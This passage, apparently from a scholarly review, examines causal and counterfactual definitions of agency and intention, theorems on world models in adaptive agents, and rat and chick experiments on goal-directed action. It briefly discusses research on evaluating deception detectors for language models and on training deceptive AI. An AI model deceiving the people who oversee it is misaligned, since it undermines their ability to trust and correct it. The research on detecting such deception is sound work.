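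Kenton and colleagues seem to want something less demanding. They say the mouse could become aware of a change in the ice through repeated trials, and their formal conditions require only that the policy be able to respond. But natural selection also responds to repeated trials, as with the moths that dive when they hear a bat. It is hard to see why the mouse should count as becoming aware by slipping repeatedly if the deaths of many moths don't count as a way of becoming aware.

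Butlin mentions an even more awkward case, from Christopher Boorse, in which a hose leaks gas and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. In a building whose hoses wear out from time to time, there will be lasting leaks if the gas is poisonous but not if it is harmless. If the repairers wore masks, they would mend the leaks in either case. So whether the hoses leak depends on what leaking does to repairers, and this dependence disappears when leaking does nothing to them. This meets both conditions for a terminal edge, so the procedure would label leaking as a decision and poisoning repairers as its goal. The theorem rules this out only by assuming that terminal edges always point to decisions.

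Nicholas Shea, whom Butlin follows here, deals with such cases by listing specific sources of function instead of giving a general definition. His list includes natural selection and learning from feedback, but not leaking hoses. We could exclude both natural selection and leaking hoses by requiring a system to adapt before it has suffered the consequences. Someone who hears that the lift is broken can take the stairs without trying the lift first, whereas natural selection cannot respond until some moths have died. But this requirement would also exclude the slot-machine program, and a mouse that can only learn about the ice by slipping on it.

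### What an adaptive policy encodes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* is about agents that can adapt as soon as they know what has changed, without further training. Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, without looking outside. She gains a point if she has it when it rains or leaves it at home when it is dry. Low air pressure brings rain with probability 0.8, and high pressure with probability 0.2. We can control the weather, and we always tell her our plans.

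With probability *k* we force the pressure to be low and let the weather follow, and otherwise we force the weather to stay dry. The chance of rain is 0.8*k*, so she should take the umbrella once *k* exceeds 0.625. As with the mouse on the ice, the point at which she switches gives us the probability of rain under low pressure, 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. We then repeat the test with high pressure, mixing it with forced rain, and get 0.2. The two probabilities differ, so we have learned from her umbrella choices alone that pressure affects rain.

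Richens and Everitt prove that this works for almost all decision problems that meet two assumptions: the decision does not affect the environment, and no single policy is best in every environment. The agent must choose the best policy for every mixture of local changes, which set or shift a variable regardless of the values of other variables. If its policies are slightly worse than the best, we can still recover an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. The first assumption excludes the mouse, because its choice affects where it ends up, but Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

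In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about agents that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can observe all of it, get from any state to any other, and choose between at least two actions. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

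Suppose a lever opens a gate with probability 0.3. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times and aim for one of two outcomes: the gate opens more than *r* times, or it opens at most *r* times. We can tell from the agent's actions which outcome it chose. Its best choice is "more than *r*" if *r* is 29 or less, and "at most *r*" if *r* is 30 or more. If it switches at 30, we can infer that the probability is about 0.3.

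If the true probability is *P*, the estimate is wrong by at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))). For *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that observe only part of their environment.

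The result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

A system that meets the causal criterion need not have a model of the world. Suppose we give a thermostat a sensor that detects when the heater has started to cool the room, and a switch that then reverses its rule. It now adapts to one change in what its actions do, but we could learn almost nothing about the world from its policy. The theorems require good performance across a very large range of changes or goals. The 2025 theorem also applies to frozen policies, provided they take goals as inputs, so a system can encode a detailed model and still fail the criterion.

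### Whether an encoded model is about the world

Being able to work out a fact from an agent's policy does not show that anything in the agent represents that fact. A table that listed the best action for every goal and situation would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem. We could extract from it the probability that the lever opens the gate, although no entry contains a probability and nobody using the table would have to think about one. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The phrase "world model" can obscure this distinction because researchers apply it to many kinds of model, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

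Beliefs can also be false, but the theorem allows for little of this because it assumes that the agent does well in its actual environment. Richens and colleagues show that we could instead assume the agent does well according to its own model. The same method would then recover that model, however mistaken. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot show that adaptation requires one.

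Dretske's account suggests another way to allow for error. If the environment changes after training has fitted a policy to it, the method will still recover the old probabilities. We could say that the policy now misrepresents the world, because training gave it the function of fitting the world as it was. This seems reasonable, but the content then comes from the policy's history, which is not part of the theorem.

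We get better evidence of representation by looking inside a system. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal states encoded the position of the pieces, and when the experimenters altered these states, its predictions changed to match the new encoded position. So the network was using the encoded position, which is more than either theorem establishes.

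*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agents as systems that can make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions, so agency requires representation. This definition excludes the gas hoses, natural selection, and simple learners that adapt without a model.

### Whether artificial learners act for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial systems can act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead. The algorithm R-Max, for example, keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of how much reward each state brings. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first action of the most rewarding sequence. DQN, by contrast, learns that moving right is worth 9 but not that moving right leads to the place where it can jump. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control,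 forward models and expected rewards*, describe reinforcement learning as choosing actions using a predictive world model, which is true of R-Max but not of DQN.

R-Max thus has something like both parts of Davidson's primary reason. One table plays the role of a belief about means and the other that of a desire, and together they cause the action. Butlin says that such systems "act on the basis of facts which count in favour of their actions".

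Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that adapting to consequences is only goal-directed control. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain may calculate the outcomes of various arm movements, but she cannot reflect on these calculations and they are not her reasons. Dung holds that reasons must be, or be represented by, beliefs that belong to the system as a whole. The system must be able to combine these beliefs with one another and with different goals, and to revise them given new evidence. According to Dung, a system acts for reasons if it has such beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, but Dung leaves open whether less would be enough.

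Acting for a reason does not seem to require reflection. A toddler who goes to the kitchen because she thinks there are biscuits there has a reason for going, whether or not she can evaluate it. In Davidson's example, a man who finally drinks a can of paint acts on a desire he never thought worth satisfying.

The example of the arm is more serious, but it works because there is a person who wants the cup, and her motor system merely serves that aim. R-Max has no such further level, since its search determines everything it does. It also meets part of Dung's condition on beliefs. Its information about the effects of actions is separate from its information about rewards, so if we changed the rewards, it could use the same information about effects to pursue a new goal. But this information has little structure, because each entry is about a whole state of the environment, not about a lever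 or a gate.

DQN and R-Max both meet the causal criterion while they are learning. But suppose a passage on many of their routes closes. A program like R-Max that keeps its tables up to date can correct a few entries and then replan every route, whereas DQN has to revise its estimates for each route separately. If acting for a reason requires a state about what the action will lead to, only the program like R-Max could qualify. Both programs adapt, so we have to look at how they do it to tell them apart.

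## Definitions of intention by what the agent would have done

Someone who acts for a reason also causes effects she was not aiming at. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) gives the example of buying coffee from a machine, which also makes the buyer poorer and wastes some water. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can be used to work out what a system's policy is for. Other researchers have used similar counterfactuals to work out which effects of a particular choice the agent intended.

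### The trolley and the loop

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also proposed a definition of intention in the 2018 paper whose treatment of causation helped with Suzy and Billy. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it. They assume that she assigns a probability and a utility to each possible result and maximises expected utility. To test whether she intended an outcome, we hold it fixed at the value her action gives it and ask whether some other action would then have at least as high an expected utility.

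Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would divert it to a side track where it will kill one man. She wants as few people as possible to die, so she pulls the lever. If the five were going to survive anyway, she would not pull it, because doing nothing would lead to no deaths rather than one. She therefore intends to save them. If the man were going to die anyway, she would still pull it, because doing nothing would lead to six deaths rather than one. So she does not intend his death.

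In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and they survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. People tend to think it is less permissible to pull the lever in this version. Whether the bystander intends the man's death now depends on the causal model. If a single variable stands for his death, and his death stops the trolley, then guaranteeing his death also saves the five. Doing nothing would then result in one death, the same as pulling the lever, so she intends to kill him. But the model could use one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death. Guaranteeing only his death would then leave the trolley running, and doing nothing would result in six deaths. In this model, she intends the trolley to hit him but does not intend to kill him.

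Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the bystander cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) defends the same kind of dependence on the choice of model in judgements about causes, on the grounds that people should be arguing about which model best describes the world. This defence is less helpful for intention, because the model has to describe how the bystander sees her options. Most people can imagine a man surviving a collision, so the model with two variables seems right for most bystanders. She does not intend to kill him, so if intention explains why the loop version seems worse, it must be her intention to hit him.

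### Bob's garage and Alice's donation

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from nearly the same idea. Under its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In their main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him, the fire is worth −3, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 7, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were going to get the payment anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he would do that instead, so he intends to get the payment. If the car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and he would still burn it, so he does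 not intend to destroy the car.

The result is also plausible if Bob dislikes Alice. Suppose that destroying her car is worth 2 to him, so that the fire is worth 9. If the payment alone were guaranteed, he would still do better to leave the garage standing, so destroying the car is a welcome extra and not something he intends. If destroying the car is worth 4, the fire is worth 11, and he would do better to burn down the garage even if the payment were guaranteed. Bob would burn it down just to destroy the car, and the definition implies that he intends both to get the payment and to destroy the car.

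Often no single benefit explains what someone does. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 and the donation costs 4, so donating is worth 5. Not donating would be worth 3 if she were guaranteed one of the benefits anyway, and 6 if she were guaranteed two. So it takes a guarantee of at least two benefits to make not donating at least as good. Ward and colleagues therefore say that she intends an outcome if it belongs to a *minimal* set that passes this test, meaning a set that would fail if we removed anything from it. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three.

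The sets have to be minimal because otherwise Alice would intend everything that happened. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter. If we guarantee the newsletter along with two of the benefits, keeping her money is again worth 6. But the set still passes without the newsletter, so she does not intend to receive it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had introduced minimal sets for a similar reason, using the example of a bomber who wants two people dead and would still plant his bomb if either of them were going to die anyway.

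Compagno proposes blocking an effect instead of guaranteeing it. If we ban athletes from competitions and they train as much as before, they were probably not training to win medals. Blocking one effect at a time would give the wrong answer about Alice, who would still donate for the other two benefits. Blocking two would stop her, because the third is worth less than the donation costs. Guaranteeing two would stop her for the same reason. When benefits simply add up, blocking and guaranteeing give the same answer, as long as we consider sets of benefits.

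Requiring a minimal set can exclude an intended benefit when another benefit leads to it. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but brings good grades, which add 10 and get her a job, which adds another 10. Guaranteeing the grades guarantees the job as well, so not studying would be worth 20, compared with 19 for studying. Guaranteeing the job alone would make not studying worth only 10. The grades are enough by themselves, so the job belongs to no minimal set, and the definition implies that the student does not intend to get a job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. If the value of 10 belongs to this feeling instead of the grades, the feeling and the job form a minimal set, and she intends both. This works, but we would know to add the variable only if we already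 knew what she intended.

What someone intends also depends on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that will impress his girlfriend when he could have taken another with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn money and to impress his girlfriend, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her. This matches how we talk, since "Why did you take that job?" can mean "rather than not working" or "rather than the other job".

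### Outcomes that the agent cannot influence

So far the 2018 definition identifies only which variables someone intends to affect. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but we also want to say that she intends the patient to live. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended value must be the best one the agent thinks possible.

They admit that this definition may be too strict. Suppose the operation has a 20 percent chance of a complete cure, worth 10, and a 20 percent chance of a long remission, worth 6. On their definition, the surgeon intends only the cure. They suggest it may be more natural to ask what she *hopes* for, which could include any reasonably good result.

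Ward and colleagues object that the requirement also counts agents as intending things they believe they cannot influence. In their example, a program recommends videos and gets a reward when the user watches. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which brings the program its highest reward, although its recommendations don't affect how likely this is. The 2018 definition wrongly implies that the program intends the user to "watch" while asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. It also wrongly implies that the program does not intend the user to watch while awake, even though that is plainly why it recommends what it does.

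They repair the definition by asking what the agent intends in each set of circumstances. We guarantee an outcome only in some circumstances, and we require that set of circumstances to be minimal too. The user who falls asleep would have "watched" anyway, so guaranteeing this adds nothing and we can leave it out. The definition also gives the right result for the surgeon. If the effort of operating reduces the value to her by 1, operating is worth 2 + 1.2 − 1 = 2.2. Guaranteeing the cure in the cases where the operation would have produced one makes not operating worth 2, which is less than 2.2. Guaranteeing the remissions as well makes it worth 3.2, so she intends both.

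Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They infer that an agent never intentionally causes something that it believes would have happened whatever it did. This does not follow, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of Frankfurt's example shows. Jones poisons Smith, and if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Suppose Jones knows this, Smith's death is worth 10 to him, and having to shoot someone is worth −2. Then poisoning Smith is worth 10 and not poisoning him is worth 8.

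- If we guarantee only Smith's death, not poisoning him is still worth 8, because Jones still has to shoot.
- If we guarantee only that Jones never shoots, Smith lives, and not poisoning him is worth 0.
- If we guarantee both, not poisoning him is worth 10.

Smith's death therefore belongs to a minimal set, so Jones intends it, even though he knows that Smith would have died anyway. This is surely right. The inference fails because it compares Jones's options without holding anything else fixed, which was also the mistake in denying that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. The definition still has a problem if Jones doesn't mind shooting people. Not poisoning Smith would then already be as good as poisoning him, so the definition would not identify anything that Jones intends.

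### Side effects that are certain to happen

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies the 2018 definition to a standard legal example. A plane's owner puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on the flight will die if it explodes. The owner would have planted the bomb even if the passengers were going to survive, so the definition implies that the owner does not intend their deaths.

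A court could still convict the owner of murder. In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if the death was a virtually certain result of the defendant's actions and the defendant realised this. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*. Ashton proposes adding it to the formal definitions. A side effect is obliquely intended if the agent thinks it is almost certain to follow from the action, or almost certain to follow if the agent achieves what it intends. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but they will certainly die if the owner's plan works.

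Ward and colleagues say that they are defining only direct intent, so this is not a counterexample to their definition. But it does limit the definition's use, because knowing that an agent never directly intends to kill people is not enough to show that it can be trusted not to kill them. Surveys would be needed to find out whether ordinary people would say that the owner killed the passengers intentionally.

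Ashton also objects that the 2018 definition requires utilities for situations that make no sense, such as an insurance payment for a plane that has not exploded. That situation makes some sense, because insurers sometimes pay by mistake. It is harder to make sense of guaranteeing that someone wins a race without running in it.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) addresses side effects without relying on what the agent would have done in other situations. It develops a logic that rejects several principles on which intending one thing would commit a person to intending other things that go with it. On this account, what someone intends depends partly on which decision problem she is trying to solve. The logic does not yet include beliefs, so it cannot replace definitions that depend on what the agent expects to happen.

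### Beliefs and behaviour

Ward and colleagues give two versions of their definition. In the *subjective* version, the causal model represents the world as the agent believes it to be, and we compare the agent's expected utilities. The nephew who lost control of his car did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle, so in his model running over the pedestrian would achieve nothing he wanted, and he therefore did not intend the death.

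We can apply the *behavioural* version to an AI system without knowing its beliefs and utilities, which we usually can't look up. The model represents the system's actual environment, and we check whether the system changes its policy when we guarantee an outcome. The sets of outcomes and circumstances must again be minimal. This test is close to the one Kenton and colleagues use for agency.

The two versions agree if, after every intervention, the agent chooses a policy that maximises its expected utility and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition matters if, for example, burning the garage costs Bob nothing. Once he is sure of the payment, burning the garage and leaving it alone are both worth 10, so by the subjective version he intends to get the payment. But if he burns the garage anyway, out of habit, his behaviour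 has not changed, so by the behavioural version he does not intend to get it.

The theorem also uses the same causal model for both versions, so it assumes that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct.

Without these assumptions, the behavioural version can ascribe intentions that an agent doesn't have. Suppose Bob hears that Alice's car has already burnt and is so upset that he goes home and forgets about the insurance. Guaranteeing that the car burns has changed what he does, so the behavioural version implies that he intended to burn it. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts, and they think it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

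*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that this is a serious problem for language models. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, and work out its beliefs from there. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many combinations fit what it does. If guaranteeing an outcome changes a model's answer, the model may have been aiming at that outcome, or the guarantee may have changed its beliefs about something else or which goal it was pursuing.

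Some systems may not have the beliefs that the subjective version requires. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's account, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A program that learns by reward might count as wanting what it gets rewarded for, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that have brought this about. But a program like DQN has no model of what its actions lead to, and the paper concedes that calling its learned estimates beliefs may stretch the word too far. The behavioural version could still apply to such a program if the program adapts.

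Later work has used these ideas fairly loosely. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition and describes it as "behavioral rather than mentalistic", which is true of only one of the two versions. It then counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's design. This shifts from the algorithm's intentions to the designer's, because the reason for a design is the designer's reason. For example, a thermostat's designers intend the room to stay warm, but it does not follow that the thermostat intends this.

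Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, replaces the yes-or-no question of intention with a numerical "intention quotient" for agents that act under uncertainty. The quotient does not require the agent to be optimal, so it can apply to people, who often pursue their aims badly.

### The intention with which someone acts

Ward and colleagues aim to define the intention *with which* an agent acts, as when Bob lights the fire with the intention of collecting the insurance. They distinguish this from acting intentionally, from intentions for the future, and from the intentionality of mental states.

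The difference from acting intentionally matters in the case of Davidson's climber. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he did not let go intentionally because, once his nerves took over, he had no alternative. That is plausible, but it assumes that the model should leave out the option of holding on. If we include it, the test implies that he let go in order to be rid of the weight, since holding on would have been just as good if the weight were going to disappear anyway. To get the right answer, we have to know already that he did not choose to let go, so the definitions do not solve the problem of deviant causal chains.

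These definitions also leave out intentions for the future, such as Bob's intention on Monday to burn down his garage on Friday. Bratman argued that such an intention settles what the agent will do, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that agents track whether they are succeeding in what they intend.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton 2021) makes commitment a requirement for intending future results. Ward and colleagues reply that their definition meets this requirement because it covers the intention with which an agent chooses a whole policy, including its future decisions. But a policy only specifies what the agent will do in each situation. A program that recalculates its best move every morning could follow exactly the same policy as a person who decided on Monday and has not thought about it since, even though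 only the person has committed herself to anything.

The definitions also don't require what Anscombe called practical knowledge, so Bob need not be able to say what he is doing or why. This is an advantage in some cases. For example, if the man who poisons Charles would still have done it after learning that Charles's pain was about to end, we have good evidence that he had some aim other than ending the pain, whatever he says.

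It is less clear whether the definitions can draw Davidson's distinction between a reason someone has and the reason he acts on. Larry could go to the barber's shop for a haircut or for a bottle of cream soda, and we stipulated that he goes for the haircut. Suppose the haircut and the soda each have a utility of 5 for him and the trip has a utility of −3, so that going has a total utility of 7. If he were guaranteed just one of them without the trip, staying at home would have a utility of 5, and he would still go. If he were guaranteed both, staying at home would have a utility of 10, and he would stay. The definition therefore implies that he goes for both. We could avoid this by giving the soda a utility of 0, because his wish for it did not move him. But then we would need to know which desire moved him before we could assign the utilities, and that is what Davidson thought we needed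 causes to explain.

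## Experiments on goal-directed action in animals

We can stipulate that Larry goes to the barber's shop for a haircut, but we need experiments to find out why a rat presses a lever. The rat may press to get a food pellet, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the press because pressing has produced food in the past. As long as the pellets keep coming, rats of both kinds behave the same way. Psychologists tell them apart by changing how much the rat values the pellet or whether pressing produces it.

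### Making the food worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the first experiment of this kind in 1981. As Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some then ate the pellets and fell ill from an injection of lithium chloride. Others had the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered nothing, and those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

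Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. The rats had learned that pressing the lever produced pellets and, separately, that the pellets were unpleasant. The lever must deliver nothing during the test, or the rats could learn then that pressing it leads to something unpleasant. Devaluing the pellets would not have slowed a rat that pressed merely because it saw the lever.

A rat might also press less because it had lost its appetite in general. Robert Rescorla ruled this out by training rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. He then made them ill once after they had consumed one of these foods, and they performed the action that had produced it less often.

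The rat may also need to find out that its tastes have changed. Balleine and Dickinson made thirsty rats ill immediately after a single session of pressing for sucrose. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less. Someone who was once ill after eating oysters may order them again and discover at the first mouthful that he can't stand them. An experimenter who left out the second tasting might wrongly conclude that the rats weren't pressing to get the sucrose.

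A fall in responding can also mislead. In the 2005 experiments, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after the session and eight received it six hours later. The next day, the rats treated immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but not the first. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but not the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. The action closest to the food depends partly on the kind of learning that makes a dog salivate at a bell, so it may decline even if the rat is not considering its outcome.

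### Making the lever useless

Suppose a rat has a 5 percent chance of getting water each time it presses a lever, and otherwise gets none. Now suppose we also give it water with a 5 percent chance in every second when it does not press. Pressing is rewarded as often as before, but now, like the mouse on perfectly random ice, the rat would do just as well by sitting still.

Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, trained 57 rats to press for water and set, for each second, the probability of water after a press and the probability of water without one. When the two probabilities were equal, the rats pressed less. Presses still earned water at the old rate, so Hammond could rule out the usual explanation that a response fades when its reward stops. This procedure is now called *contingency degradation*.

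Free water might also reduce pressing by making rats less thirsty or by keeping them busy drinking. Dickinson and Charles Mulatero controlled for this in 1989 by using two levers that delivered different foods. When they gave the rats one of the foods for free, pressing fell more on the lever that delivered that food.

Contingency degradation changes what an action brings about, as the causal criterion requires, while devaluation changes only what the result is worth.

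### A belief test and a desire test

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes used such experiments to say when an animal acts intentionally. Their starting point is close to Davidson's. As they restate it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), we should explain an animal's action by its mental states only if experiments show that a desire and a belief about the action's effects rationally combined to produce it. The action therefore has to pass two tests. If a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food, it should stop when pressing no longer does so, and if it presses because it wants the food, it should also stop when the food loses its value.

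Neither test alone shows that an action is goal-directed. A dog may salivate less at a food that has made it ill, but it does not salivate in order to get food. A response strengthened by rewards may also fade when the rewards stop, even if the animal does not know what the response was for. Rats moderately trained to press a lever pass both tests.

A chick running to its food seems at least as purposeful as a rat pressing a lever. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 very young chicks in an alley with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they had to walk away from the food to reach it. If the cup was 50 centimetres away and the chick walked 10 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 20 centimetres and ended up 60 centimetres away. If the chick instead walked 50 centimetres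 in the other direction, the cup travelled 100 centimetres and caught up with it. For the control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they only had to walk further than usual towards it.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute in each to reach the cup. When only the cup moved, the chicks with reversed food reached it in 35 percent of trials and the controls in 99 percent. When the visible surroundings moved along with the cup, the figures were 22 and 94 percent. In most of the failed trials, the chick chased the cup away. Once Hershberger switched off the apparatus, every group reached the cup in at least 96 percent of trials.

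Heyes and Dickinson take such results to show that a chick's approach to food does not rest on a belief about what walking achieves. Hershberger himself explains the results by proposing that animals control what they see, and that their muscles automatically do whatever normally makes a chosen object look larger. When the food's movement is reversed, each correction increases the error, as with the thermostat whose heater cools the room. Yet Hershberger still describes the chicks as trying to carry out an intention to get closer to the cup. They all agree that the walking is automatic, but disagree about whether there is an intention behind it.

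Some chicks also did better than these averages. One stood sideways and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was directly in front of it, then lowered its head and ate, succeeding in 54 of its last 60 trials. When only the cup moved, nearly all the chicks learned to walk to the place where the cup would meet them, but after a while they began turning towards the cup too early and chased it away again.

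A four-day-old chick that has barely walked might fail the belief test even if it has the right belief, because it can't yet use that belief to control what it does. Similarly, people learning to reverse a car with a trailer often turn the wheel the wrong way, even when they know which way the trailer will go.

### What Allen and Bekoff objected to

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff thought these tests were too harsh. They pointed out that the chicks still got food in about 30 percent of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the cup leads to food.

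Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon. A small visual signal had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which it pecked. The signal no longer predicted food, and the pecking died out. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had been pecking because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief rather than restarted the pecking.

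This explanation is convincing for the pigeon but less clearly applies to the chicks. The pigeon only had to refrain from pecking, whereas the chicks had to walk away from something they were looking at.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that nobody can test a belief on its own. If an animal doesn't change its behaviour, it may lack the belief, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give the example of rats switched from hunger to thirst. The switch might be expected to change how much the rats want a sucrose solution, but it affects their pressing only if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson mean their tests to be useful in practice, not logically conclusive. They think some such tests are essential because people readily see purposes in behaviour, even in a sunflower turning to the sun.

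The deeper disagreement is about where to test animals. Bekoff and Allen (1997), in *Cognitive Ethology*, explain that ethologists prefer conditions close to those in which an animal's abilities evolved. Heyes and Dickinson reply that behaviour will look rational in those conditions whether the animal reasons or has evolved to respond appropriately without reasoning, so only unusual conditions can distinguish the two. Their argument seems right, but it makes passing the tests much more informative than failing them. A rat that slows down when its lever becomes useless has shown that it can adapt to something its ancestors never met. An animal that fails in a strange apparatus may still reason about more familiar things.

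Finally, Allen and Bekoff suggested that a mental state could have content without producing action through a belief about means and ends. For example, a bee's "cognitive map" might represent its surroundings even if nothing the bee does passes both tests. Heyes and Dickinson ask how we could know this unless the map can control behaviour that makes sense given what it represents. That is a fair question about evidence, but it doesn't show that such states lack content. On Dretske's account, an internal state gets its content from what it indicated during learning, whether or not the behaviour it now controls would pass the desire test.

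### The digger wasp

The best-known example of apparently purposeful behaviour that breaks down in unusual conditions comes from digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. A female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to look around. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the popular version of the story, she will do this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous by using it to illustrate how mindless such behaviour is.

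In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Fred Keijzer compared the story with the original observations and found the evidence much more mixed. Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the repetition in 1879, did move one wasp's cricket about forty times. But at another colony he found wasps that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later observers also found that wasps varied. The story is true of some wasps but does not show that the species can only repeat itself.

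Even the wasp that repeatedly checks her burrow does not clearly fail the belief test. Moving her cricket does not change the result of dragging it, which still brings it to the entrance each time. The disturbance might also be a good reason to check the burrow again. A better test would make checking useless or harmful and give her a chance to learn this.

### Goal-directed action and habit

Rats can also stop passing the desire test after more training. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500, which went on pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call behaviour a *habit* if a situation triggers it regardless of what its result is now worth, and *goal-directed* if it depends on its result.

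Experiments on brain damage suggest that different parts of the brain support goal-directed action and habit. In 2004 and 2005, Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and colleagues studied the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. After damage to its outer part, rats remained sensitive to devaluation even after training that produces habits in healthy rats. Rats with damage to the inner part kept pressing for a devalued food after training that leaves healthy rats goal-directed.

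But practice does not always produce habits. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which rats were rewarded according to how many times they pressed a lever. Their pressing remained goal-directed and seemed to become more so over time. One possible reason is that pressing faster earns more food on this schedule. If food instead becomes available about once a minute, a rat that presses 60 times a minute gets hardly any more than one that presses 10 times, so it has less evidence that its pressing matters.

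It has been even harder to produce habits in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) knew of only one experiment in which longer training had done so, and they failed to produce the effect in five experiments of their own. In the first, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, told the students they had done so, and showed them the signals again. Responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. Longer training made no significant difference to how well the students adjusted.

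The second experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal, and also found no steady increase in habits. Two others repeated the earlier successful experiment and did not get its result. The statistical evidence from the first two experiments is weak, and 96 trials is very little practice compared with years of taking the same route to work. The results still show that repeating a simple action in a laboratory is not a reliable way to make people act out of habit.

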